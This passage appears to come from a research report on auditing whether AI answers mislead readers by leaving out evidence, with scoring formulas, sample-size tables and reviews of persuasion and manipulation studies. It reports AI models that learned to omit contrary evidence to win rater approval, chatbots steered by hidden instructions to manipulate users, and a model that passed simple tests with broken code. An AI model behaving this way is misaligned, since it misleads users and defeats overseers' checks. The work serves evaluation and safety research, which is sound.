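### Three ways to score the result

Let p0 be a reader's belief without the answer and p1 the belief after reading it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The simplest score is

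shift towards the truth = |p0 − y| − |p1 − y|.

The score is positive if the reader ends up closer to the truth. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, used a score of this kind with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated political claims on a five-point scale, saw other people's responses and could then change their rating. Those who also saw a message from an AI designed to argue accurately moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 points for those who saw only other people's responses. The 0.25-point difference is about 6% of the scale's length.

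The second score uses the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, which is the squared distance between a belief and the truth:

change in Brier score = (p0 − y)² − (p1 − y)².

This score is also positive if the reader's judgment improves. Because it squares the errors, it penalizes confident mistakes more. If a claim is false, a reader whose belief in it rises from 40% to 50% loses 0.09, while one who goes from 80% to 90% loses 0.17.

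The third score compares the two versions of the answer:

misleading effect = average belief after the answer − average belief after the answer with the omitted evidence restored.

When each reader gives only one rating, the auditors calculate all three scores from group averages. For the Brier score, they average the squared distances in each group and subtract one average from the other.

Each score can detect a problem that another misses. Suppose a claim is true and everyone starts at 50. A confusing answer moves half its readers to 90 and half to 10. The average belief is still 50, so the average shift towards the truth is zero. But the Brier score, which is the average squared distance from the truth, rises from 0.25 to 0.41, which means the answer made readers less accurate overall.

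An answer can also help readers and still mislead them. Suppose average belief in a true claim is 50 without an answer, 68 with the cited answer and 90 once the experts restore the missing evidence. The answer moved readers 18 points towards the truth, so the first two scores are both favorable. But the misleading effect is −22 points, because readers would have moved another 22 points towards the truth if the answer had included the missing evidence.

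The misleading effect doesn't capture harm from falsehoods, because an invented statistic in an answer also appears in the restored version. Both versions might lead readers to rate a false claim at 70 when they would otherwise have rated it at 40. The misleading effect would be zero, and only the comparison with the no-answer group would show the 30 points of harm.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an AI whether a supplement relieves migraine. It doesn't, so the claim that it does is false and y is 0. The AI's answer accurately quotes and links to one favorable trial, but leaves out a review of all the trials, which found no benefit. The numbers in this example are invented.

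| | No answer | Cited answer | Answer with the review restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief that the supplement works | 50 | 68 | 40 |
| Shift towards the truth | | −18 points | +10 points |
| Change in Brier score | | −0.21 | +0.09 |
| Average approval (1–5) | | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The Brier figures assume that beliefs are equally spread out in all three groups. In that case the spread cancels, and the change depends only on the averages: 0.50² − 0.68² = −0.21 and 0.50² − 0.40² = +0.09.

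The misleading effect is 68 − 40 = 28 points. Readers ended up 18 points further from the truth than if they had read nothing, while the complete answer would have moved them 10 points closer to it.

A check of the citations would find nothing wrong. Reader approval wouldn't reveal the problem either, since readers slightly preferred the misleading version.

To compare the two differences, suppose that individual approval ratings and beliefs both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 point and 25 points respectively. If the auditors pick one random reader of each version, the reader of the misleading version will believe the false claim more strongly 79% of the time, but will give the higher approval rating only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Training a model on thousands of such ratings would still reward it, slightly but consistently, for leaving out the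 review.

### How many readers would an audit need?

The number of readers depends on how small an effect the auditors want to detect. For a comparison of two groups,

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ d²,

where SD is the standard deviation of readers' beliefs and d is the effect in points. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. With a standard deviation of 25:

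| Effect to detect | Readers per group |
|---|---|
| 28 points | 13 |
| 5 points | about 390 |
| 2 points | about 2,450 |

A standard deviation of 25 is realistic if readers rate the claim before and after reading the answer and the auditors analyze the change. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they asked an AI for everyday advice, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. In a similar experiment with 488 people, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found standard deviations of 25.0 and 22.6 in its two groups. If readers give only one rating and their beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is about 29, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 520 readers per group.

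A developer would usually care more about a model's average effect over many questions than about any single answer, so auditors can pool the results and use only a few readers per question. Before averaging, they must reverse the sign of the misleading effect for true claims, so that a positive number always means the omissions moved readers away from the truth. Otherwise, an answer that made readers too hopeful about one drug would cancel out one that made them too worried about another.

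Pooling works better with more questions, because some answers mislead much more than others. If the misleading effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the average is

√(τ² ÷ questions + 2 × SD² ÷ (questions × readers per version of each question)).

Suppose τ is 10 points and the auditors can afford 2,500 readings of each version in total:

| Questions | Readers per version of each question | Smallest average effect they could reliably detect |
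|---|---|---|
| 20 | 125 | 6.6 points |
| 100 | 25 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2.3 points |

Experts would have to list the omitted evidence for all 500 questions, and their time may cost more than the readers' time. Auditors can recruit fewer readers by having each one rate answers to several questions, as Wu and colleagues did when they gave each participant 24 trials. But readers who have seen several answers with evidence on both sides may become more suspicious of a one-sided answer, so the auditors should check whether later answers have smaller effects than earlier ones.

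Researchers have run experiments of this size. Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments had about 110 people per issue. The British government's AI Security Institute ran them jointly with several universities (AISI, *How do AI models persuade?*). *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four developers, with 19,145 participants. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so experiments with people can reveal differences between models as well as an average effect.

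Pooled results are a poor guide to single answers. With 25 readers per version, the standard error for one question is about 7 points. If a model gave 100 answers and none of them misled anyone, the worst would still appear to mislead by about 18 points by chance. Auditors should retest any suspicious answer with new readers before concluding that it misleads.

### Repeating the audit during training

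A developer who trains a model on approval could run the audit several times during training. Each round should use the same questions, which must never appear in the training data, and new readers. It also needs a new no-answer group, because a news story about the supplement could change people's beliefs between rounds. The experts can list all the relevant evidence for each question at the start, and then check which items each new answer leaves out.

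Here is an invented example of what a developer might find, averaged over many questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Approval (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Shift towards the truth, cited answer | +12 points | +5 points |
| Shift towards the truth, omitted evidence restored | +16 points | +18 points |
| Misleading effect | 4 points | 13 points |

Raters like the new answers better but make less accurate judgments with them than with the old ones, so the training has rewarded something other than informing people. The other rows suggest that the loss comes from evidence the model has learned to leave out, because the new answers inform readers at least as well as the old ones once that evidence is restored.

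If the third row had fallen from 16 points to 9, the misleading effect would have stayed at 4, so omissions would not explain the decline. The developer should then look for false claims or confusing writing. If approval rises and accuracy stays the same, the model's answers may just have become more pleasant to read, which is harmless.

Worryingly, Wen and colleagues found that approval and mistakes both rose. They did not test versions with the omitted evidence restored, which could have shown how much of the damage came from selective quotation.

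Tracking changes in the misleading effect takes more readers than measuring it once, because auditors are comparing two differences, each with its own random error. To detect a 5-point change between two rounds on one question, they need about 785 readers per group, compared with about 390 to detect a 5-point effect in a single round.

### Belief-based measures that AI researchers already use

Several groups of AI researchers have measured what a listener believes instead of counting false statements. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, wanted to know which ways of supervising an AI reward it for telling the truth. In their test, an AI argues for the right answer to a question in one run and for the wrong answer in another. After each run, a judge gives the probability that the answer the AI argued for is correct. The agent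 score difference is

log(probability of the true answer after the case for it) − log(probability of the false answer after the case for it).

If the judge gives the honest AI a probability of 0.8 and the dishonest one 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A positive score means that telling the truth is the better way for an AI to get the judge's agreement.

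For their experiments, the researchers used a version based on the Brier score, which simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. It is 0.4 in this example and can't exceed 2. They tested it on 100 grade-school math problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| What the judge had to go on | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
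| One side's argument, with a chance to ask questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate between both sides | 1.37 to 1.42 |

A rater who reads a cited answer is in the second situation. In that situation, an honest AI had no more advantage than if the judge had ignored the argument and trusted its own opinion. Letting the judge ask questions made the results much worse, perhaps because it gave the AI more chances to talk a weak judge into a wrong answer. A debate helped only a little. People might respond differently, and math problems have few true facts that favor a wrong answer.

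Auditors could adapt the method to cited answers by having a model write two answers to the same question, one for each side, using only accurate quotations. In the migraine example, readers of the favorable answer gave the false claim a probability of 0.68. Suppose readers of an answer arguing against the supplement gave the true conclusion a probability of 0.72. The score would be 2 × (0.72 − 0.68) = 0.08, so a model would gain almost nothing by arguing for the truth instead of the false claim. This score measures the incentive to mislead, while the misleading effect measures how much an answer the model actually gave misled readers.

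Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also explain why the judge's accuracy is not enough. A judge who believes everything will usually be right if the AI is usually truthful. An audit has the same problem. Readers' beliefs may look accurate only because the model happened to take the right side on most questions, and those readers would have no protection if a later version took the wrong side.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a measure called belief misalignment. In one of their tasks, an AI seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house. The measure adds up how far the buyer's beliefs about the house's features are from the truth, subtracts the same total from before the conversation, and divides by the number of things the seller said:

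belief misalignment = (total error after − total error before) ÷ number of seller's messages.

As an invented example, suppose a house is small and has no garage, but the buyer initially gives a 50% chance to it being spacious and the same chance to it having a garage. The total error is 1.0. Two messages then praise the "comfortable" living room without mentioning a garage, and the buyer's estimate for "spacious" rises to 80%, raising the total error to 1.3. Belief misalignment is 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15, though the seller may have said nothing false. Apart from the division, belief misalignment is the shift towards the truth with its sign reversed, added up over several facts.

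Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the number of false statements. A measure of how much the buyer's beliefs changed in any direction reached 0.74, which is too close to 0.79 to separate with 60 conversations. The ratings show only that belief misalignment tracks people's sense of what is deceptive. The study didn't measure any person's beliefs, because the buyer was a language model and another language model estimated what it believed.

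Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a penalty in training. Their best model scored 0.11 on misalignment, 78% lower than the 0.49 of a standard model of the same size. But it did worse at the seller's task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. The experiment shows that developers can use a measure of belief to train a model as well as to evaluate it.

### Human studies of manipulation

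*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About two-thirds then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to favor one side. The others turned over cards with written arguments for one side. Everyone then gave their view again and could back it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment.

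In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and both did so more often than the cards. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring beliefs, and the eight tactics did not include leaving out contrary evidence.

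Because the cards were also one-sided, the study measured what a conversation adds to one-sided information. It can't show how far the cards or the conversation moved people from what they would have believed with all the evidence. The choice of cards also affected the results. The supplement cards were reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may be one reason the AI seemed less effective on health. An audit would replace the cards with a version that restores the missing evidence.

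Results in India usually differed from those in the US and the UK, so an audit's readers should come from the countries where people will use the model. Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation of its testing for harmful manipulation, which suggests that developers can include experiments with thousands of people in their safety testing.

Anthropic has studied a related problem in conversations with its model Claude. One of its criteria for calling a conversation disempowering is that the person's beliefs about reality became less accurate as a result. It found that potentially disempowering conversations are becoming more common. But researchers can't tell from a conversation what the person would have believed without it. They need a randomly assigned control group to estimate that.

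Software that looks for manipulation in a text can't replace belief measurements either. Shen and colleagues used prompts from earlier research to have GPT-4o rate their 1,035 conversations. Its ratings of truthfulness had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed (0.004). The strongest correlation, for overall persuasiveness, was only 0.14. Individual changes in belief are noisy, so even a perfect rating could not have had a correlation close to 1.

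### Can AI models stand in for readers?

An audit would be much cheaper if AI models could take the place of human readers. Recent studies suggest that the models often predict the direction of an effect correctly but don't reliably predict its size.

Shen and colleagues gave four models each conversation and the person's starting belief, and asked them to predict the belief afterwards. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points, only slightly lower than the error of about 22 from predicting the average change for everybody. Part of the correlation may come from the starting beliefs, since a person who starts at 95 has more room to go down than up.

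An audit needs averages, and the models did better on those. Their average predictions were off by less than 3 points. The misleading effect is a difference between two groups, so prediction errors distort it only if they differ between the two versions. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, overestimated the change in belief when the AI in the conversation had a harmful goal. In Yun and colleagues' study, spin swayed the models more than it swayed clinicians, so a simulated audit with those models would have exaggerated how much the spin misleads doctors.

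*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics. When given each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias towards one side. None could predict the starting opinions from a person's demographics and personality, so an audit would have to collect these opinions from people. The simulated readers also changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by less each time. Even if the average change were correct, this would distort the Brier score, which depends on how many readers end up far from the truth. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them, which a developer would need them to do to compare two answers.

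Other studies have also found that models are unreliable on the size of an effect. Hoq and Weninger (2026) repeated a survey experiment about judging accuracy with models instead of people in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*. Several effects went in the right direction, but their size varied from model to model. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that for some interventions even the direction of the simulated effect was the opposite of the human one. Attitudes and behavior were also more closely connected in the simulated data than in people, so simulated readers would probably exaggerate how much a change in belief affects what people do.

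Better simulations may be possible. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) also found that models given simple instructions don't change their beliefs the way people do. He built a simulated listener that keeps an explicit record of its beliefs and updates them after each message using the rules of probability.

For now, simulated readers are more useful as an addition to human ones. Suppose a developer runs a simulated audit of 10,000 answers and gets an average misleading effect of 6 points. It also tests a random 200 of these answers with people. For those 200, the simulated average is 5.5 points and the human average 3.5, so the simulation is 2 points too high. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is

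6 + (3.5 − 5.5) = 4 points.

The correction works on average even if the simulation is bad, as long as the 200 answers are a random sample. A bad simulation adds less information. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a way to measure how much a simulation adds. The measure is the amount of human data an ordinary statistical model would need to predict people's behavior as well as the AI does. If that amount were 30 readers, simulated readers could help the auditors decide which answers to test first, but they could not replace the 390 readers per group needed to detect 5 points.

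Training a model against simulated readers is riskier than using them to evaluate it. Abdulhai and colleagues' model learned to leave the buyer with accurate beliefs, as estimated by a language model. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned what satisfies that estimator, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed simple tests without working properly. To find out which, a developer would have to run the audit with people who had no part in the training.

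## When does a belief-shift score give the wrong verdict?

A belief-shift audit can favor a misleading answer or penalize an honest one if the auditors use the wrong score or comparison. Better comparisons solve some of these problems. Auditors can only limit others, which arise because the audit relies on what people say they believe.

### Selective evidence for a true claim

Suppose a claim is true, readers' belief in it starts at 50, and the full evidence justifies a belief of 75. An answer that quotes only the favorable studies raises their belief to 90. This answer shifts readers 40 points towards the truth, while a complete answer would shift them 25, so the incomplete answer gets the higher belief-shift score. We can see that it leaves readers 15 points too confident only by comparing their belief with what the full evidence justifies.

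The omission is a problem even though readers ended up closer to the truth, because a model that answers this way will also leave out evidence when the claim is false. Of 100 claims for which the evidence justifies a belief of 75, about 25 will be false, and selective answers would leave readers at 90 on all 100.

| Average over the 100 claims | Readers at 50 | Readers at 75 | Readers at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
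| Distance from the truth (points) | 50 | 37.5 | 30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The average distance keeps falling as readers become more confident, so a model trained on the simple score would learn to push every reader to 100. The Brier score is lowest at 75, so it can detect exaggeration, but only if the audit includes claims that looked likely and turned out to be false. To find some, auditors could look for claims that a large recent study has settled, and give the model only pages that predate the study.

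The pooled misleading effect has a related weakness. If auditors reverse its sign for true claims, these 15 points of overconfidence count as −15 and cancel out 15 points of error elsewhere. Averaging the absolute gaps doesn't work either, because with 25 readers per version, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 5.6 points. Auditors can instead average the squared gaps and subtract the part due to chance, which is 2 × 25² ÷ 25 = 50. If every answer left readers 15 points too high or too low, the squared gaps would average about 275, and subtracting 50 would leave 225, or 15².

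### Misleading evidence and misleading selection

An honest answer can score badly because the best available study happened to give the wrong result. In the earlier example of a treatment that either works or doesn't, each study of a useless treatment had a 40% chance of a positive result. If the only study of a useless treatment is positive, a reader who starts at 50 should move to 64, so an answer that reports the study accurately moves her 14 points away from the truth. Even with ten studies, a useless treatment would get at least six positive results about one time in six, and six out of ten is enough to justify the same belief of 64.

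Here the evidence itself is misleading, and the model has selected nothing. Auditors can distinguish this problem from misleading selection by comparing the answer with a version that restores all the evidence. Suppose the answer moves readers 30 points away from the truth, to 80, and readers of the restored version end up at 64. Then 14 of the 30 points come from the evidence and 16 from the selection.

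This works only if the experts restore evidence that the model could have found when it wrote the answer. If they add a trial published a month later, they penalize the model for omitting evidence that was not yet available. Readers may also misjudge complete evidence, for example by moving their belief to 80 after a single small study. The misleading effect would then be zero even though readers were too confident. When experts can calculate the justified belief, auditors should also compare readers' beliefs with that figure.

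### Questions without a settled answer

Many questions worth auditing, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, have no settled answer. Auditors can't measure whether readers moved towards the truth on these questions, but they can measure how much readers' beliefs change when they see the omitted evidence. If that evidence moves readers by 20 points, their earlier belief depended on not having seen it, whichever side is right.

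Experts may also disagree about what an answer left out. Each expert can then write a restored version for the auditors to test. Suppose belief is 68 after the original answer, 40 after one expert's version and 55 after the other's. The misleading effect is 28 points measured against the first version and 13 against the second. Both comparisons show that the answer left belief too high, and 13 is a cautious estimate of how much. If belief were instead 80 after the second version, the auditors could not tell whether the answer left belief too high or too low.

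If readers change their judgments when an answer's omitted evidence is added, that doesn't prove the answer misled them, because they may be responding to the amount of added material. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including debating champions. Across 13 conditions, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Auditors can test for this with a placebo version that adds the same number of true but irrelevant claims. If the placebo moves readers by 5 points, that much of the measured shift can't be attributed to the omission.

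### Do participants tell researchers what they want to hear?

Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers hoped to find. Telling people this did not affect the findings, and even paying participants to confirm the hypothesis changed the results only sometimes. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with 2,254 participants, reached the same conclusion.

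Other evidence is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies and found that cues about the hypothesis moved responses towards it by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 common tasks and used the responses to calculate limits on the demand effect. These limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

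On a belief scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these two averages come to about 5 and 3 points. Demand effects of that size could explain a misleading effect of 3 points, but not one of 28. Demand effects are probably smaller in an audit, where nobody tells participants what to expect. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

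Each reader in the audit sees only one version of the answer and doesn't know that another exists. Demand effects, where readers give the ratings they think the researchers want, would therefore distort the misleading effect only if they differed between the two versions. The comparison with the no-answer group is more vulnerable, especially if readers rate the claim both before and after the answer.

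### Do the effects last?

Belief shifts measured within minutes may not last. For this reason, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of conversations with a chatbot, treats its immediate results as upper bounds on lasting change.

The longest follow-up suggests that most of the effect disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants five to ten months after the contest between AI and human persuaders. The AI's effect on their political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers point out that inattention or a wish to please can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. The remaining effect is good evidence that some of the original 12.9 points were real, but it doesn't show whether the rest faded or was never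 a real change of opinion.

Shifts in factual beliefs may last longer than shifts in political opinions. *Just the Facts* cites an earlier experiment in which an AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs had barely changed after two months.

A shrinking gap between groups can also be misleading. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a two-month follow-up of AI conversations that corrected misconceptions about psychology, and found in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that such gaps can change because the comparison group changes. In the migraine example, suppose readers of the selective answer fall from 68 to 66, while readers of the restored version forget the review and rise from 40 to 52. The gap halves from 28 points to 14, but the misled readers are hardly better informed.

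Auditors could survey readers again later, but they would need far more readers to detect an effect that has faded. If only 14% of a 5-point effect remains, as in the political follow-up, they would have to detect a difference of 0.7 points. That takes about 20,000 readers per group instead of 390, so a delayed survey is practical only for large effects or pooled results. The immediate shift still matters when people act soon after reading, such as when someone asks about a supplement while shopping for one.

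### Does a change in belief change behavior?

Beliefs and actions can respond to different things. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the conditions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 conditions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05.

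With only 15 conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment gives a clearer reason for doubt, because giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A belief-shift audit would similarly miss an answer that got people who already believed in a supplement to buy it.

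In *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change*, Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues (2023) found a closer connection on health. They asked 183 people to rate 16 health claims and divide a $100 donation among related campaigns, then told them which claims were true. People whose beliefs changed more also changed their donations more. In a second experiment, on political claims, this held only for Democrats on topics Democrats care about. The donations in the health experiment cost participants nothing, so they are weak evidence about expensive or difficult choices.

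Auditors can also have participants make a decision with something at stake, such as whether to spend part of their bonus on the supplement. But for someone who asked a factual question, a false belief is a bad outcome even if they never act on it.

### Readers who start with different beliefs

The same answer can get different scores from different readers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on detail and confidence, detailed responses moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. The average shift was 10.6 points for hesitant responses, 15.6 for neutral ones and 13.2 for very confident ones.

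People with weaker initial beliefs moved further, and the type of response made more difference to how far they moved. Participants who thought the AI agreed with them moved about 25 points less than those who thought it disagreed, partly because they had less room to move in its direction.

Readers' starting beliefs would affect the score even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. It should move a reader who is 50% confident in the claim to 75%, but a reader who is 90% confident only to about 96%. The score is 25 points for the first reader and 6 for the second, although the evidence is equally strong.

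In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, the AI's effect did not vary significantly with starting belief. But everyone in the analysis began at 50 or higher and the AI argued against their belief, so their belief had plenty of room to fall. Readers in an audit may start on either side of 50.

A developer can't compare a score of 12 points from a migraine forum with one of 8 points from the general public, because the two groups may start with different beliefs. To compare two models, auditors should randomly assign readers from the same pool to each. If they must compare separate audits, they can weight the readers so that both groups have the same mix of starting beliefs.

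### What would a model learn from the score?

If developers train a model to have a small misleading effect, it may learn to write answers that barely change readers' beliefs at all. Hesitant wording reduced the average shift by about a third in Wu and colleagues' experiment. If it did the same to both versions of the migraine answer, belief would be 62 after the selective answer instead of 68, and 43 after the restored one instead of 40. The misleading effect would fall from 28 points to 19, even though the model had not restored any evidence.

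Hedging also has drawbacks. The AI was always right on the factual questions in that experiment, so a smaller shift towards its position usually left people less accurate. Across all questions, people moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of cases after a hesitant response, compared with 17.6% after a neutral one.

Developers can make hedging less rewarding by comparing every answer with a fixed reference answer written by experts. If readers of the reference end up at 40, the hedged selective answer is still 22 points off, because the model's wording can't change the reference. An empty answer that left readers at 50 would be 10 points off. When the evidence is weak, the reference will be tentative too, so a model isn't penalized for being equally tentative.

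The reference differs from the model's answer in style and length as well as evidence, so comparing the two can't show how much of the gap comes from omissions. Auditors still need the restored version to measure that. It would be safer to train on the reference and the Brier score together, and keep the misleading effect for diagnosis.

### Informing and debriefing participants

An audit deliberately shows some participants misleading answers. This is easier to justify than an experiment with invented falsehoods, because the model would give the public these answers anyway. But the participants didn't ask the question, and a participant with migraine might act on what she reads.

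Warning readers in advance that an answer might be one-sided would be more honest but could change the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. Auditors who warned readers would therefore be measuring the answer's effect on unusually wary people.

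Researchers usually explain a study to participants afterwards, in a debriefing. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that this often fails. Misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points, and hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher after a standard debriefing. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have done nothing. Standard debriefings worked better for harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

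Clayton and colleagues then tried a detailed fact-check immediately after the belief questions, and made participants tick a box to confirm that they had seen false information. This improved accuracy by more than two points on a seven-point scale in two experiments, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect. Some of the gain may be a demand effect, since people who have just confirmed that a claim is false are unlikely to rate it as true.

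Some evidence suggests that the effects of detailed debriefings last. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them invented COVID-19 stories and explaining that these were false. Belief in the stories had declined, and their small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. The study had no comparison group without a debriefing, because the researchers were unwilling to leave anyone misinformed during the pandemic, so some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting.

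In an audit's debriefing, participants can't truthfully confirm that they saw false information if every sentence was accurate. Auditors should instead explain how the omitted evidence changes the conclusion, and check that participants understood. On an unsettled question, the debriefing should give the best evidence on each side and leave the question open. A debriefing can also mislead people. Some of Clayton and colleagues' participants had to affirm that there is "no evidence" that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese laboratory. A reader could easily take that to rule out a laboratory leak, which is still in dispute.

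## What makes misleading evidence less persuasive?

Some remedies give readers the evidence that an answer left out, while others only warn them that something may be wrong. In the example of ten studies of a treatment, readers who got a warning could justify only part of the correction, because they still didn't know what the missing studies had found. In experiments, accuracy instructions, corrective conversations and feedback on correct answers have all reduced misplaced belief, but someone who asks a chatbot an everyday question rarely gets a correction or learns the right answer.

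A remedy can also make people doubt good answers. In the migraine example, a warning that halved every shift in belief would help readers of the misleading answer, leaving them at 59 instead of 68, but it would make readers of the complete answer less accurate, at 45 instead of 40. An experiment that tests only misleading answers can't detect this harm.

### Exposing a chatbot's tactics

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported on an interface that shows people how a chatbot is manipulating them as they talk to it. Their 488 American participants each asked for advice on one of eight subjects, such as productivity or trusting companies with their data. The chatbot had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, which the participants rated from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

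A random 238 participants also saw disclosures. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure used, and participants could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. Belief moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with the disclosures and 15.3 points without them. The disclosures made the researchers' opinion of the chatbot obvious, so some of the difference may be a demand effect, but the average demand effects in earlier research were much smaller than 12 points.

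The disclosures protected people from being misled but did not inform them about what the chatbot was leaving out. Participants who saw the disclosures started at an average of 35.5 and ended at 38.8, close to where they would have been if they had never asked the chatbot. Few tried to find out what was missing. Only 5.5% of their messages asked for another perspective, and 1.1% asked for sources or proof.

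The interface would probably miss accurate but selective claims. It labels tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, and a real quotation from a favorable trial need not involve any of these. The labels also came from the chatbot, which had to choose a tactic and hidden motive before each reply for the interface to display. A model that learned to quote one-sidedly because raters approved of it may have no such plan to display.

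Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11). Omissions should be even harder to identify, because there is no phrase to highlight.

Disclosing a source's motive could help readers allow for selective evidence. But the researchers tested all the disclosures together, so it is unclear how much disclosing the motive contributed. Their AI also used emotional pressure, which people may find easier to dismiss once someone points it out. In *Just the Facts*, where the AI relied on evidence, telling people its goal in advance made little difference.

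The experiment had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the disclosures would also make good advice less persuasive. One result suggests that distrust can spread to AI assistants in general. After everyone had learned about the manipulation, agreement that such assistants have their users' best interests in mind had fallen by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among participants who saw the disclosures, and by 0.06 points among the others.

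### Highlighting and verification buttons

A more selective warning marks only the doubtful parts of an answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of SUVs using an AI search tool based on GPT-3. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. For some participants, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if GPT-3 had generated the number with a probability of 50% or less. Others also saw the more probable numbers highlighted in green.

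On the task where the AI was likely to get a measurement wrong, 26% of participants chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting only and 58% with both colors. On the two tasks where the AI was reliable, all three groups did about equally well, so the highlighting did not make people less likely to choose correctly.

It worked mainly by getting people to ask again. The researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first in the difficult task, so a second query was likely to produce the right number. Outside the laboratory, the AI might repeat its mistake when asked again.

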